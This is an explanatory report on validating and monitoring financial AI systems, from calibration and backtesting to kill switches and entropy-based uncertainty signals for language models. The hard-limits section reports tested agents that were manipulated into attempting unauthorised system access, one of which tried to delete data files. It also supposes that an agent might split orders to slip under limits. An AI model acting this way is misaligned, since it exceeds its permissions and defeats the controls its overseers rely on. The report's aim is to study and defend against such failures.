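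US supervisors' 2011 guidance, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 11-7, made comparing predictions with outcomes a core part of model validation. In April 2026, SR 26-2 from the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced that guidance. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI. It therefore covers a bank's credit-scoring and fraud models but not a trading agent built on a language model, the kind of system that most needs new methods.

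The EU's AI Act, which is legally binding, classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts those that detect financial fraud. The supplier of a credit-scoring system must collect data on the system's performance throughout its life. The lender must monitor the system in use, suspend it if it seems to endanger people's fundamental rights, and report serious incidents. A bank can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules already required by financial services law. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

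### Testing predictions against outcomes

Lenders test a credit model's calibration and its discrimination, which is the ability to rank borrowers by risk. Suppose a lender has made 10,000 loans across the five score bands used earlier and now has a full year of outcomes.

| Score band | Loans | Predicted defaults | Upper limit of chance | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (riskiest) | 1,000 | 120 | 137 | 180 |
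| 2 | 2,000 | 120 | 138 | 180 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 120 | 138 | 180 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 30 | 39 | 45 |
| 5 (safest) | 1,000 | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| Total | 10,000 | 395 | 427 | 593 |

If the model were right and borrowers defaulted independently, the number of defaults in a band would exceed the limit in the fourth column at most about one time in twenty.

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen borrower who did not, with ties counting as half. A model that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and one that ranks perfectly has an AUC of 1. The predicted and actual defaults in the table both give an AUC of 0.71. The model ranks borrowers as well as its developers expected, so a lender that looked only at the AUC would miss that defaults are 50% higher than predicted.

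The calibration test does detect the problem. In band 3, the standard deviation of the number of defaults is √(4,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), or about 11, so 180 defaults is more than five standard deviations above the 120 predicted. The test becomes weak when defaults are rare. The safest band has 60% more defaults than predicted, but the difference is three people and could easily be chance.

Borrowers do not default independently. A recession pushes up defaults in every band at once, so chance can produce a wider range of default rates than the table shows. The lender's default rate of 5.9%, instead of the predicted 3.95%, might mean that the model is wrong, or that the model was built to predict an average year and this was a bad year.

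Backtesting helps separate these explanations. The lender takes applicants from several past years, scores them using only what it knew at the time, and compares the predicted defaults with the actual ones. If the errors cancel out over good and bad years, the model may be sound and the lender may only need to hold more capital for bad years. If the model predicts too few defaults in most years, it needs recalibrating.

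Banks' trading desks have long used a stricter form of backtesting. A desk's risk model estimates a daily loss that the desk should exceed on only 1 day in 100, or two or three days in a 250-day trading year. In 1996 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, introduced a traffic-light scheme for these models. Up to four days of such losses in 250 is green, five to nine is yellow, and ten or more is red. A correct model has about an 11% chance of reaching yellow and a 0.03% chance of reaching red, so these thresholds have stated error rates, unlike the PSI's rule of thumb. However, a model whose limit is exceeded on 2 days in 100, twice as often as it should be, still has about a 44% chance of a green result.

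A firm can also compare its model with a challenger, a second model that it runs on the same cases. The FSB recommends this benchmarking especially when there are too few outcomes to test against, and notes that it works best when the challenger uses different data or methods. In one FSB case study, a large international bank built a machine-learning model for its trading business and tested it against the simpler model already in use. The bank kept the simpler model after finding that the new one did not consistently do better and that its training data did not represent the data it would receive in live use.

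Disagreement between two models identifies which decisions to review, but not which model is right. Suppose both models approve the same 5,500 of 10,000 applicants, and each approves another 500 whom the other would decline. If the lender follows its current model, it will eventually learn whether that model's extra 500 borrowers repaid, but not whether the other model's 500 would have.

### When outcomes come late or never

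The main objection to judging by outcomes is delay, which can be expensive. Suppose a lender makes 2,000 loans of £5,000 a month and loses 60% of the amount when a borrower defaults. If concept drift in January raises the default rate two percentage points above the prediction, each month's loans produce 40 extra defaults and £120,000 in extra losses. By the time January's one-year outcomes are complete, the lender has made 12 months of such loans, whose extra losses total £1.44 million.

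The lender can shorten the wait by watching early arrears, as long as it compares loans of the same age. For example, if 0.8% of earlier loans were 30 days behind after three months, the lender should expect 16 such loans among January's 2,000. If it finds 28, it has good evidence of a problem by the end of April. But early arrears are a proxy. They are more likely to reveal borrowers who could never afford the loan than those who lose their job in month nine, and a payment holiday can hide arrears altogether.

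A bank can have analysts investigate a random sample of payments for fraud immediately, instead of waiting for customers to dispute them. The sample has to be random and include payments that the model classified as safe, or the bank will learn only about the kinds of fraud that the model already flags. A lender can have experienced underwriters reassess a sample of new loans. This measures whether the model's decisions match those of the underwriters, who may make the same mistakes.

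Missing outcomes are harder to deal with, because waiting doesn't help. They also distort the measures. On the predicted figures in the table, the AUC is 0.71 for all five bands, but if the lender had declined everyone in the riskiest band, it would be 0.66 for the remaining four. The model is the same in both cases, but the second excludes the applicants who were easiest to tell apart from the rest. A lender that tightens its cut-off may therefore see its model's AUC fall and wrongly conclude that the model has got worse.

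One partial remedy is to ask a credit bureau how declined applicants fared with other lenders. This covers only those who borrowed elsewhere, who are probably safer than those whom every lender declined, and their loans may have had different terms. Another is to assume that declined applicants would have behaved like approved ones with the same score. That assumption often fails near the cut-off, where underwriters approve some people because of information that the model lacks, such as a letter from a new employer. The approved applicants are then better risks than the declined ones with the same score, and the lender cannot tell from its own records how much better.

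The cleanest remedy is to approve a small random sample of applicants whom the model would decline. Suppose the lender makes 200 such loans of £5,000 to people just below the cut-off, with a predicted default rate of 15%. It should expect 30 defaults and a loss of about £90,000 before interest, and it would learn the true default rate to within about five percentage points. The lender could then discover that the model had been turning away people with a default rate of 7%, but it could not distinguish 15% from 13%. The test can also harm borrowers, because the lender expects some of them to be unable to repay. Rules on affordable lending restrict how far below the cut-off it can go.

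A bank can check a blocked payment more easily, by asking the customer. This works well if a thief has stolen the customer's card details, but badly if a fraudster has persuaded the customer to make the payment, because the customer may insist that it is genuine.

### The Knight Capital loss

Hard limits do not depend on outcomes. The standard argument for them is based on the case of Knight Capital, a trading firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, Knight lost more than $460 million because of a fault in ordinary, non-AI software. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, described the failure in its 2013 order against the firm.

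Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange was about to launch a scheme for retail orders, and Knight's engineers wrote new router code for it. This code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code reused the flag, or software switch, that had once turned Power Peg on.

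Power Peg had a second, hidden fault. It was supposed to stop sending small orders once a counter showed that they had filled the customer's order. In 2005, engineers moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

In late July, a technician copied the new code to Knight's servers but missed one of the eight, and nobody checked the work. From about 8 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them.

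Trading opened at 9.30. Seven servers handled the new retail orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending small orders because it no longer registered when the original ones had been filled. Staff saw that something was wrong but didn't know the cause. They guessed that the new code was at fault and removed it from the seven working servers, which made Power Peg run on those as well.

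In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and about $3.15 billion of short positions in other stocks. Most of the loss came from getting out of these positions. The SEC later fined the firm $12 million, and Knight merged with a rival in 2013.

A cap on total exposure would have helped, but a cap on the size of each order probably would not have, because the individual orders were small. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account in which the unwanted positions built up, but it had not connected this limit to the systems that sent orders. Its main risk-monitoring tool relied on people to notice a problem on a screen. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a $2 million limit that blocked orders could have stopped the trading almost at once.

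The case also weakens the argument for relying on alerts. Knight received 97 warnings before the market opened, but none of them stopped the router from trading. After staff noticed the problem, their first repair made it worse because they were diagnosing the fault while the router was still trading.

### Limits before, during and after an order

EU rules now require controls for most of these failures. MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, has a detailed regulation on firms that trade by algorithm, known as RTS 6, which has applied since January 2018. Before an order leaves the firm, automatic controls must check its price, value and volume, and the number of messages the firm is sending to the exchange. Another control, aimed at runaway loops like Knight's, counts how many times a strategy has run. At a set number, the system switches itself off until a designated member of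 staff turns it back on.

Both the trader in charge and an independent risk function must monitor the algorithm's trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of the event that triggers them. The firm must also keep checking its total exposure after trades go through, and it must have a kill function that can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders at every exchange. The kill function covers only the firm's own orders, whereas an exchange can halt trading for everyone.

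Firms need several controls because each catches different errors. Suppose a trading agent confuses pence with pounds and tries to buy 10,000 shares at £250 each when the market price is 250 pence. The order is worth £2.5 million, so it passes a £5 million cap on order value, but a check against the market price blocks it because the price is 100 times too high. If the agent instead tried to buy £4 million of the wrong company's shares at the market price, the order would pass both checks, and only a cap on the position in that company might catch the mistake.

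A firm can use similar limits outside trading. A bank might let its fraud model block at most 3% of payments in any hour without approval, so that a broken data feed can't block every customer's payments. The FSB's draft suggests that agents handling money should need human approval, or approval from two people, for transactions above a set value. It also suggests denying agents direct access to payment systems and listing the actions they may never take. There is some evidence that such restrictions matter. DIGIT, citing the FSB's final version, reports that in tests at a large life insurer, people could manipulate AI agents into attempting to access unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files.

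Hard limits protect only against problems that someone has anticipated. They also don't measure the quality of decisions that stay within them. An agent that makes a poor £1 million trade every day will never breach a £5 million per-trade limit. A capable agent might also learn to split a large order into permitted pieces, so a firm should limit totals as well as single actions.

Stopping a system also has drawbacks. If a bank switches off its fraud model, it has to let every payment through, block them all or use a cruder method. A firm that halts a trading agent still holds whatever the agent bought. The FSB's definition of a kill switch therefore includes gradual steps from autonomous to human operation as well as a complete shutdown. The RBI expects banks to plan fallbacks such as manual processing or a back-up model. A firm that has never rehearsed its fallback may hesitate to use the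 switch when it needs to act quickly.

### Doubts about human review

The remaining safeguard is a person who checks what the system does. In 2026, regulators openly questioned the most familiar form of this check, a "human in the loop" who approves every decision. Executives at the Bank of England and the FSB suggested that keeping firms accountable overall matters more, according to Alexander (2026) in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*.

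Approval alone offers little protection. If a trader reviews 300 orders a day from an agent and three are bad, the trader can approve them all without reading them and be right 99% of the time. Careful review takes effort and seldom finds anything, so attention drifts. The RBI's draft lists automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and decision fatigue as risks that banks should consider. Some decisions, such as payment fraud checks, also take a fraction of a second, and a person can't review them without delaying every payment.

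The FSB's draft therefore describes several lighter forms of oversight. People can step in only for unusual or low-confidence cases, or set the agent's boundaries and leave individual decisions to it. The draft accepts that machines may do most of the active monitoring, provided the firm and its staff remain accountable. But a person accountable for thousands of decisions they never saw may have little practical control over them. UK regulators have not settled how this should work. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, named managers answer personally for parts of a firm's business. The FCA has asked how the regime would operate when AI takes over tasks that people used to oversee directly, according to Covington's *UK financial services regulators approach to artificial intelligence in 2026* (2026). The FCA's later Mills Review of AI in retail finance leaves the regime unchanged,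 though A&O Shearman, in *Report issued by the Mills Review*, expects clarification on how it applies to autonomous AI.

Firms can measure whether their reviewers are useful. The FSB suggests investigating cases where people nearly always approve an agent's recommendations, or override them so often that the agent seems to have the wrong aims. The override rate is hard to interpret by itself. If it falls from 8% to 2%, the agent may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped reading its recommendations. To find out which, a firm can plant orders it knows are bad, with a safeguard to keep them from reaching the market. If reviewers catch 26 of 40, the firm can decide whether catching about two-thirds of bad orders is good enough.

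Lenders can also judge overrides by their results. Suppose underwriters approve 200 applicants whom the lender's model would have declined, with an average predicted default rate of 12%. If 10 of them default instead of the expected 24, the underwriters evidently know something that the model's predictions don't reflect. If about 24 default, the underwriters' judgement has added nothing to those predictions. The lender can't run the same test on applicants whom the model would have approved and the underwriters declined.

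## The case for output entropy

Human reviewers can read only a small share of a system's decisions, and outcomes arrive late or, for declined loans, not at all. Output entropy can be calculated from probabilities the system has already produced. A fraud model returns a probability of fraud for every payment, and a language model assigns a probability to each token it might write next. A firm that stores these probabilities can work out within milliseconds how uncertain the system was about each decision.

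Other signals of confidence take extra work. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that token probabilities are the only confidence signal a language model has by construction, whereas a user has to ask for a statement such as "I am 80% sure". A firm can also have a second language model grade the answers, but *Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) notes that this grading costs more as traffic grows, so in practice firms grade only a small portion of the answers.

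Entropy also suits text, such as a trading agent's commentary on the news, which has no bands for calculating a PSI. The hope is that a system spreads its probabilities more evenly on unfamiliar cases.

### Entropy for a model that gives a score

For a model with two possible results, such as default or no default, the predictive entropy is the Shannon entropy of the two predicted probabilities.

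| Predicted probability of default | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.14 |
| 12% | 0.53 |
| 23% | 0.78 |
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 77% | 0.78 |

This entropy depends only on the predicted probability, so for a single decision it adds no information beyond that probability. It also peaks at 50%, while lenders usually set their cut-off far lower. The credit model in *CredWise* (2026), for example, predicts default whenever the calibrated probability reaches 23%. An applicant at that cut-off has an entropy of 0.78 bits, while an applicant at 50%, more than twice the cut-off, has 1 bit. A lender that wants underwriters to review borderline applicants should select them by their distance from the cut-off instead.

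Average entropy is a little more useful. In the earlier five-band example, it rises from 0.22 to 0.25 bits when applicants move towards the risky end and falls to 0.20 when they move equally far towards the safe end, although the PSI is the same in both cases. But the average predicted default rate also shows the direction of the shift, and a credit committee will understand it more easily. Like the scores themselves, neither average reacts to pure concept drift.

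Entropy is more informative when the model is an ensemble, a set of models whose predictions are averaged. Take a random forest of 100 decision trees and two applicants, each with an average predicted default probability of 50%. For the first applicant, every tree gives 50%. For the second, half the trees give 2% and half give 98%. The averaged prediction has an entropy of 1 bit in both cases. The average entropy of the individual trees' predictions is 1 bit for the first applicant but only 0.14 bits for the second, and the remaining 0.86 bits measure how much the trees disagree. Agreement on 50% suggests that the application itself is ambiguous, while disagreement is more typical of applicants unlike those in the training data, whom a monitor should look for.

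### Token entropy for a language model

Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 entries. Token entropy is the entropy of this distribution. Suppliers that reveal log-probabilities usually give them only for the most likely tokens, up to 20 at each step, so a firm has to approximate the entropy by summing over those tokens.

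Suppose a trading agent has to write "buy", "hold" or "sell" next, and the supplier returns log-probabilities of −0.105, −2.66 and −3.91. Raising e to these powers gives probabilities of about 90%, 7% and 2%. Another 17 tokens share 0.9%, and the rest of the vocabulary shares 0.1%. The top 20 tokens give an entropy of 0.62 bits. If 10,000 other tokens share the last 0.1% equally, the full entropy is 0.64 bits, so the top 20 tokens underestimate it by only about 0.02 bits.

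Memoli Buffa and Del Corro used Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, to compare how well entropy from the top 20 tokens and entropy from the whole vocabulary separated right from wrong answers to mathematics problems. The AUC, here the chance that a wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a right one, typically differed by about 0.002 between the two.

Differences in wording can make token entropy high even when the model is certain of its recommendation. For example, a model might be certain that a loan should go ahead but split its probability between "Approve the loan" and "I recommend approval". An order in a fixed format mostly avoids this, because the firm can measure entropy at the one token that states the action. However, many agents write out their reasoning first. After a paragraph that argues for buying, "buy" is almost certain to come next, so entropy at that token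 is low even if the agent would have argued for selling on another run.

Some suppliers don't reveal log-probabilities. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a workaround, which is to feed the finished answer to a second, openly available model and calculate the entropy from that model's probabilities. This measures the second model's uncertainty about the text, and the two models may have learned different things.

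### Semantic entropy, step by step

Semantic entropy removes the effect of wording by asking the same question several times and comparing what the answers mean. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, brought it to wide attention in the journal *Nature*. Three of the four authors had introduced the measure at a conference the year before. It has three steps:

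1. Sample several answers to the same question, with enough randomness that they can differ. The *Nature* paper used ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model can judge.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals so that they sum to one, and calculate the entropy.

If the supplier doesn't reveal probabilities, a lender can, for example, ask a language model ten times for a recommendation on the same application and use the share of answers in each group in place of the probabilities.

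| Recommendation | Answers | Share (p) | −p log₂ p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 7 | 0.7 | 0.360 |
| Refer to an underwriter | 2 | 0.2 | 0.464 |
| Decline | 1 | 0.1 | 0.332 |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | | 1.157 |

The result is about 1.16 bits, compared with a maximum of 1.58 for three equally common recommendations. (Many papers use natural logarithms, which would give 0.80.) If the lender grouped the answers by exact wording and all ten were worded differently, the entropy would be 3.32 bits, even if all ten recommended approval.

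Grouping takes judgement. If two of the seven approvals came with a lower credit limit and the lender counted them separately, the entropy would rise to 1.76 bits. Farquhar and colleagues give a similar example, in which their method counted an exact date and the year alone as different answers, and so reported uncertainty that did not matter.

Ten samples also give only a rough estimate of entropy. If a model would recommend approval 95% of the time and refusal 5%, the true entropy is 0.29 bits, but in about 60% of tests all ten answers will agree and the estimate will be zero.

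The *Nature* paper tested six language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on five sets of questions about trivia, general knowledge, biology, web searches and school mathematics. None of the questions came from finance. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignored meaning and 0.687 for a classifier trained on labelled answers. According to the paper, the method targets answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and does not address errors a model makes consistently.

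In *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also rephrase the question to get a wider range of answers, and they group the answers more stably. They report better detection than strong existing methods on two general question sets. Five identical wrong answers have a semantic entropy of zero, so *Semantic Energy* (2025) proposes a different score.

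Results also vary with the model and the questions. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) compared methods on a Llama model with one billion parameters. On trivia, average token entropy had an AUC of 0.58 and semantic entropy 0.77, but on another question set the AUC of semantic entropy was 0.54, close to guessing. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) gave the same trivia test to four small models, and the AUC of semantic entropy ranged from 0.75 to 0.88.

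### Entropy Sentinel

A firm that monitors thousands of answers a day may care more about how many are wrong than about which ones. Entropy Sentinel estimates that number from the top 20 log-probabilities. Once in use, it needs no extra samples and no second language model.

The method calculates the token entropy at each step of an answer and summarises these entropies in 17 numbers. Ten describe their distribution: the mean, standard deviation, maximum, five percentiles and two measures of shape. One is their sum, and the other six come from the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. A small classifier, trained on answers already marked right or wrong, uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. The average of these probabilities over a group of answers is the group's estimated accuracy.

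Memoli Buffa and Del Corro tested this on nine language models with 3 to 20 billion parameters, using ten sets of science and mathematics problems. They trained the classifier on one to four sets and estimated each model's accuracy on the others. For their main results, they chose two pairs of training sets in advance and used only the ten numbers that describe the distribution.

The better training pair combined easy school mathematics with olympiad problems. With this pair, the average error in estimated accuracy on the eight unseen sets ranged from 3 percentage points for Phi-3.5-Mini to 15 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. With a pair of medium difficulty, it ranged from 9 to 19 points. Training on a single set gave median errors of 20 to 27 points, probably because the classifier saw too few examples of either success or failure. The choice of training problems mattered much more than the type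 of classifier.

A simpler method did at least as well. It takes only the highest token entropy in each answer and counts the share of answers on the good side of a threshold. Its median error over all the training choices was 0.08, against 0.13 for the main version of Entropy Sentinel, and the two tied at 0.09 with the better pair. But the simpler method works only when every answer is either right or wrong, and much of what a financial firm would monitor, such as a summary of a company's results, can be partly good.

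To test graded answers, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro used 1,300 conversation turns based on real users' requests, in 11 categories. GPT-5.4-Mini, another language model, scored each response from 1 to 10. They trained the classifier on ten categories and used it to predict the average score in the eleventh. For four of the nine models, the predictions correlated closely with the scores, at 0.79 to 0.91. For the other five, the correlations ranged from −0.22 to 0.54, and none was clearly different from zero.

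Success on the science problems did not predict success in conversation. The estimates for the smaller Ministral model had a correlation of 0.98 with its true accuracy on the problems but −0.22 with its conversation scores. With only 11 categories, each correlation is imprecise, so the link may exist for more than four models. Even the good results show agreement with only one automatic judge, which may be biased. None of the data came from finance, so a firm would have to repeat the test on its own model and traffic. It would also have to retrain the classifier after changing the model's instructions or settings, since these changes can shift entropy without affecting quality.

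### Why averages can be reliable when single scores are noisy

Suppose a bank's language model answers 1,000 questions about company accounts. A calibrated classifier gives 500 of the answers a 70% chance of being right and the other 500 a 90% chance. These scores are a poor guide to any one answer, with an AUC of only 0.66. If the bank rejected the lower group, 350 of those 500 answers would be right.

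The average is much more informative. The bank should expect 800 right answers, with a standard deviation of about 12, so the true accuracy will usually be within 2.5 percentage points of 80%. If the next month's questions are harder and 800 answers fall into the lower group, the estimate drops to 74%, which is far too large a change to be due to chance.

Errors in individual scores largely cancel in an average if some scores are too high and others too low. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro found this pattern in their data. How well the scores separated right from wrong answers explained less than 10% of the variation in the group estimates' error, and some estimates were accurate even though the separation was close to chance.

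Averaging does not remove an error that all the scores share. If every probability is ten points too high after a change of model, the average of a million answers will also be ten points too high. A firm therefore still needs people to mark a small random sample of answers every month or so to check the estimates.

### Tests on financial tasks

There is less evidence from finance. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Financial Foundation Models*, Zhao, Sun and Xu (2026) reviewed tests of uncertainty measures for language models and other large general-purpose models in finance. They found 24 studies that met their criteria and counted 26 pairings of a method with a type of task. Six pairings used a score taken directly from a model, a class that includes token entropy, and two used repeated sampling. Most of the work on financial decisions concerned trading and hedging, with little on lending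 or underwriting.

The most useful test so far is in Wang's *Confidently Wrong* (2026). Three language models with 8 or 9 billion parameters answered questions that required a calculation from company filings. The questions came from two public collections, FinQA and TAT-QA. The models got 60 to 70% of the roughly 6,100 FinQA questions right. Wang then compared several measures of uncertainty. None is strictly an entropy, but all are based on the same output probabilities or on repeated answers.

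| Signal | Extra cost per answer | AUC for detecting wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Best score from token log-probabilities | None | 0.59–0.71 |
| Model's own true-or-false verdict on its answer | One more pass through the model | 0.66–0.73 |
| Agreement among eight new samples | Eight more answers | 0.65–0.84 |

The signal that needs no extra computation is the weakest, which somewhat undermines the argument for using it to save computation. Agreement among samples did best for Llama on both collections, but the model's own verdict did better than agreement for Qwen.

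Singha (2025), in *Detecting AI Hallucinations in Finance*, reports a less favourable result for semantic entropy, an AUC of 0.50 on 200 answers about company filings, which is no better than chance. Adding measures of how much the filing raised the answer's log-probability brought the AUC to 0.89, with 12 calls to the model per answer. But half of the answers were correct, and the other half were copies that Singha had altered, for instance by changing a revenue figure. Semantic entropy is calculated from new answers sampled for the question and filing. Both were the same for the correct and altered versions, so semantic entropy could hardly have distinguished them. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well semantic entropy detects errors that a model makes by itself.

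Two other studies show how much the spread of repeated answers depends on the model. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) ran financial tasks 16 times under each condition. With the randomness setting at zero, two small models gave the same answer every time, whereas GPT-OSS-120B was consistent in only 12.5% of runs. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), a language model made three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses. About 96% of the variation was between responses and about 4% was between repeated forecasts for the same response. Such consistency helps auditors but leaves little variation for semantic entropy to measure. An entropy threshold that suits one model could therefore be useless for its replacement.

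High entropy can also be correct. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 models credit memos about simulated companies and compared their estimated probabilities of default with the exact ones, which were known. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 came closest on credit, as measured by relative entropy. One memo describes a healthcare company with strong cash flow but limited access to refinancing during a recession. Its true probability of default is 12.3%, so a perfect model's output would have an entropy of 0.54 bits. If a bank receives more applications from companies like this one, average entropy will rise even though the model is working perfectly.

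### Sending uncertain cases to people

The most common practical use of these scores is to decide which cases a person should see. Statisticians call this selective classification, an idea that *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) traces to a paper from 1970. The system decides a case itself if the uncertainty is below a threshold and otherwise passes it to a person. Coverage is the share of cases that the system decides, and selective risk is the average loss (often the error rate) on those cases. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) sets the threshold on Shannon entropy. For cases above it, the paper considers either withholding the prediction or showing it to the human decision-maker with a warning.

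A score used to decide when a model should abstain only has to rank cases correctly. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that language models' risk scores were poorly calibrated across a range of tasks but often still useful for this decision. The scores worked best on tasks where the model already did well, so a firm can't rely on them to make up for a weak model.

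Wang found that people would catch the following shares of all errors on the FinQA questions if they reviewed the answers with the worst true-or-false verdicts.

| Share of answers reviewed | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 21% | 18% |
| 20% | 37% | 36% | 32% |
| 30% | 50% | 48% | 44% |

A random 20% of answers would contain about 20% of the errors, so the 20% selected by the ranking would contain nearly twice as many. For Qwen, more than half of the selected answers would be wrong, compared with 30% overall, which would give reviewers a good reason to stay alert. But the error rate among the remaining answers would fall only to about 24%, far too high for a bank to use them unchecked.

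Strict error-rate targets are particularly hard to meet. Phillips and colleagues tuned the threshold to a chosen error rate on one set of questions, then tested it on another. With one model on biomedical questions, entropy scores could bring the error rate down to 15% only if the system declined to answer nearly every question. Adding a classifier trained to recognise correct answers from the model's internal activations improved results in most of their tests.

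In payments, the threshold should depend on costs. *Neutralizing Structural Inequality in the Nigerian FinTech Sector* (2026) describes a system for card terminals that counts a missed fraud as ten times as costly as a human review. If reviewers never made mistakes, a review would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a missed fraud exceeded 10%. The system uses a random forest of 100 trees. It sends a payment to an analyst if the trees' average entropy is above the 85th percentile, on the theory that such uncertainty comes from an unreliable network connection. It sends payments to a supervisor based on a second measure, meant to detect gaps in what the model has learned.

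That second measure is a form of conformal prediction, the main alternative to entropy for routing. It gives each transaction a set of possible labels rather than a score. The set is just large enough to contain the true label at a chosen rate, such as 90%. If the set contains only "legitimate" or only "suspicious", the system decides, and otherwise a person does. In *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (2026), the sets from three models contained the true label for 89.6 to 90.7% of transactions, and the large majority held a single label. This gives a bank a stated error rate, which an entropy threshold lacks. But at a rate of 90%, the set still leaves out the true label one time in ten, and the guarantee assumes that new transactions resemble those used to calibrate the method.

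A bank that uses entropy to decide which payments analysts review can also use it for monitoring, provided the threshold is a fixed number of bits. Suppose the bank sets the threshold at the 85th percentile of a reference month. On a day when the model is unsure about everything, the review queue would grow from 15% to perhaps 30% of payments, and the bank would know that something had changed. It would also need twice as many analysts, or a rule for which payments to leave unchecked. If the bank instead always reviews the most uncertain 15% of payments, the queue stays the same length on such a day.

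## The case for measuring internal disorder

Output entropy can reveal a problem only after it has affected the probabilities behind a system's answers. Supporters of internal gauges argue that a system can become disordered internally while its decisions still look normal, so measuring that disorder would give a firm time to repair the system before it made bad loans or trades.

In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) argues that performance measures mostly reflect common cases, while damage starts with rare ones. Suppose 2% of a lender's applicants are self-employed people with irregular incomes, and the model's accuracy for them falls from 80% to 40%. Its overall accuracy falls by only 0.8 percentage points, which few lenders would notice.

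Another version of the argument concerns agents that keep notes. *Intelligence Entropy Principle and the ADE Stability Engineering Framework* (Liu, 2026) describes agents whose memory fills with outdated and contradictory data while the software reports no errors. A trading agent might have one note that the firm holds 10,000 shares in a company and another that the firm has sold them. Its orders would look sensible until it relied on the wrong note.

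### Spectral entropy and effective dimension

The most precisely defined of these gauges is spectral entropy, which applies Shannon's formula to a network's activations. To calculate it for the language model behind a trading agent, a firm would take four steps:

1. Run the model on a set of inputs, such as 2,000 old news stories, and record the activations of one layer for each story.
2. Calculate the covariance matrix of these activations, which shows how much each one varies and which ones vary together.
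3. Find the matrix's eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue is the amount of variation along one direction, meaning one fixed combination of activations.
4. Divide each eigenvalue by their total, so that the shares add up to one, and calculate the entropy of the shares.

Raising 2 to the power of this entropy gives the effective dimension, the number of equally used directions that would have the same entropy. Here are two examples for a layer with five directions.

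| Share of largest direction | Share of each of the other four | Spectral entropy | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 2.00 bits | 4.0 |
| 90% | 2.5% | 0.67 bits | 1.6 |

In the first row, the largest direction contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 bits and the other four contribute 4 × 0.125 × 3 = 1.5 bits, for a total of 2 bits. In the second, the contributions are about 0.14 and 0.53 bits, for a total of about 0.67. The maximum for five directions is 2.32 bits, reached when all five are equal. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) divides the entropy by this maximum so that the result always lies between 0 and 1, which gives 0.86 for the first row and 0.29 for the second.

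Other researchers calculate a spectral entropy from a layer's weights, or an entropy from a model's attention (how strongly it draws on each part of an input). Truong and colleagues warn against treating these measures as interchangeable, because a network's activations can reorganise without a proportional change in its weights. A supplier that reports "spectral entropy" needs to specify which matrix it used.

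Spectral entropy does not depend on what the directions represent. If a credit network's largest direction used to follow income and now follows postcode, the entropy can stay the same. The measure also requires a neural network. Gradient-boosted trees, which some lenders use for scoring, have no layers of activations.

The gauge is also of little use for a model that never changes. If the firm runs the model on the same 2,000 stories each time, the activations are the same apart from rounding differences, so the reading stays steady. If the firm uses each day's news instead, the reading changes with the news, and the gauge becomes another measure of data drift. Internal gauges are therefore most useful for systems that change between checks, either because the firm retrains them or because they keep a memory from one task to the next.

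### Which way the gauge should move

A firm that monitors spectral entropy has to know whether a fall is good or bad. In experiments by Truong and colleagues, a fall was a good sign. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on arithmetic with remainders. Such a network first memorises its training examples and much later learns the rule, when it suddenly becomes able to answer new questions. In all ten runs, the normalised spectral entropy fell below about 0.61 before the network gained this ability, on average 1,020 training steps before.

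Truong and colleagues also tested whether the fall in entropy affected learning. Mixing the network's activations to keep entropy high delayed learning by about 5,000 steps. In a larger test that also kept the size of the weights on its normal course, the delay was about 8,300 steps. But the threshold was different for another task (0.655), and entropy also fell in a simpler type of network that never learned the rule, so even in this controlled setting, low entropy did not guarantee that the network had learned anything useful.

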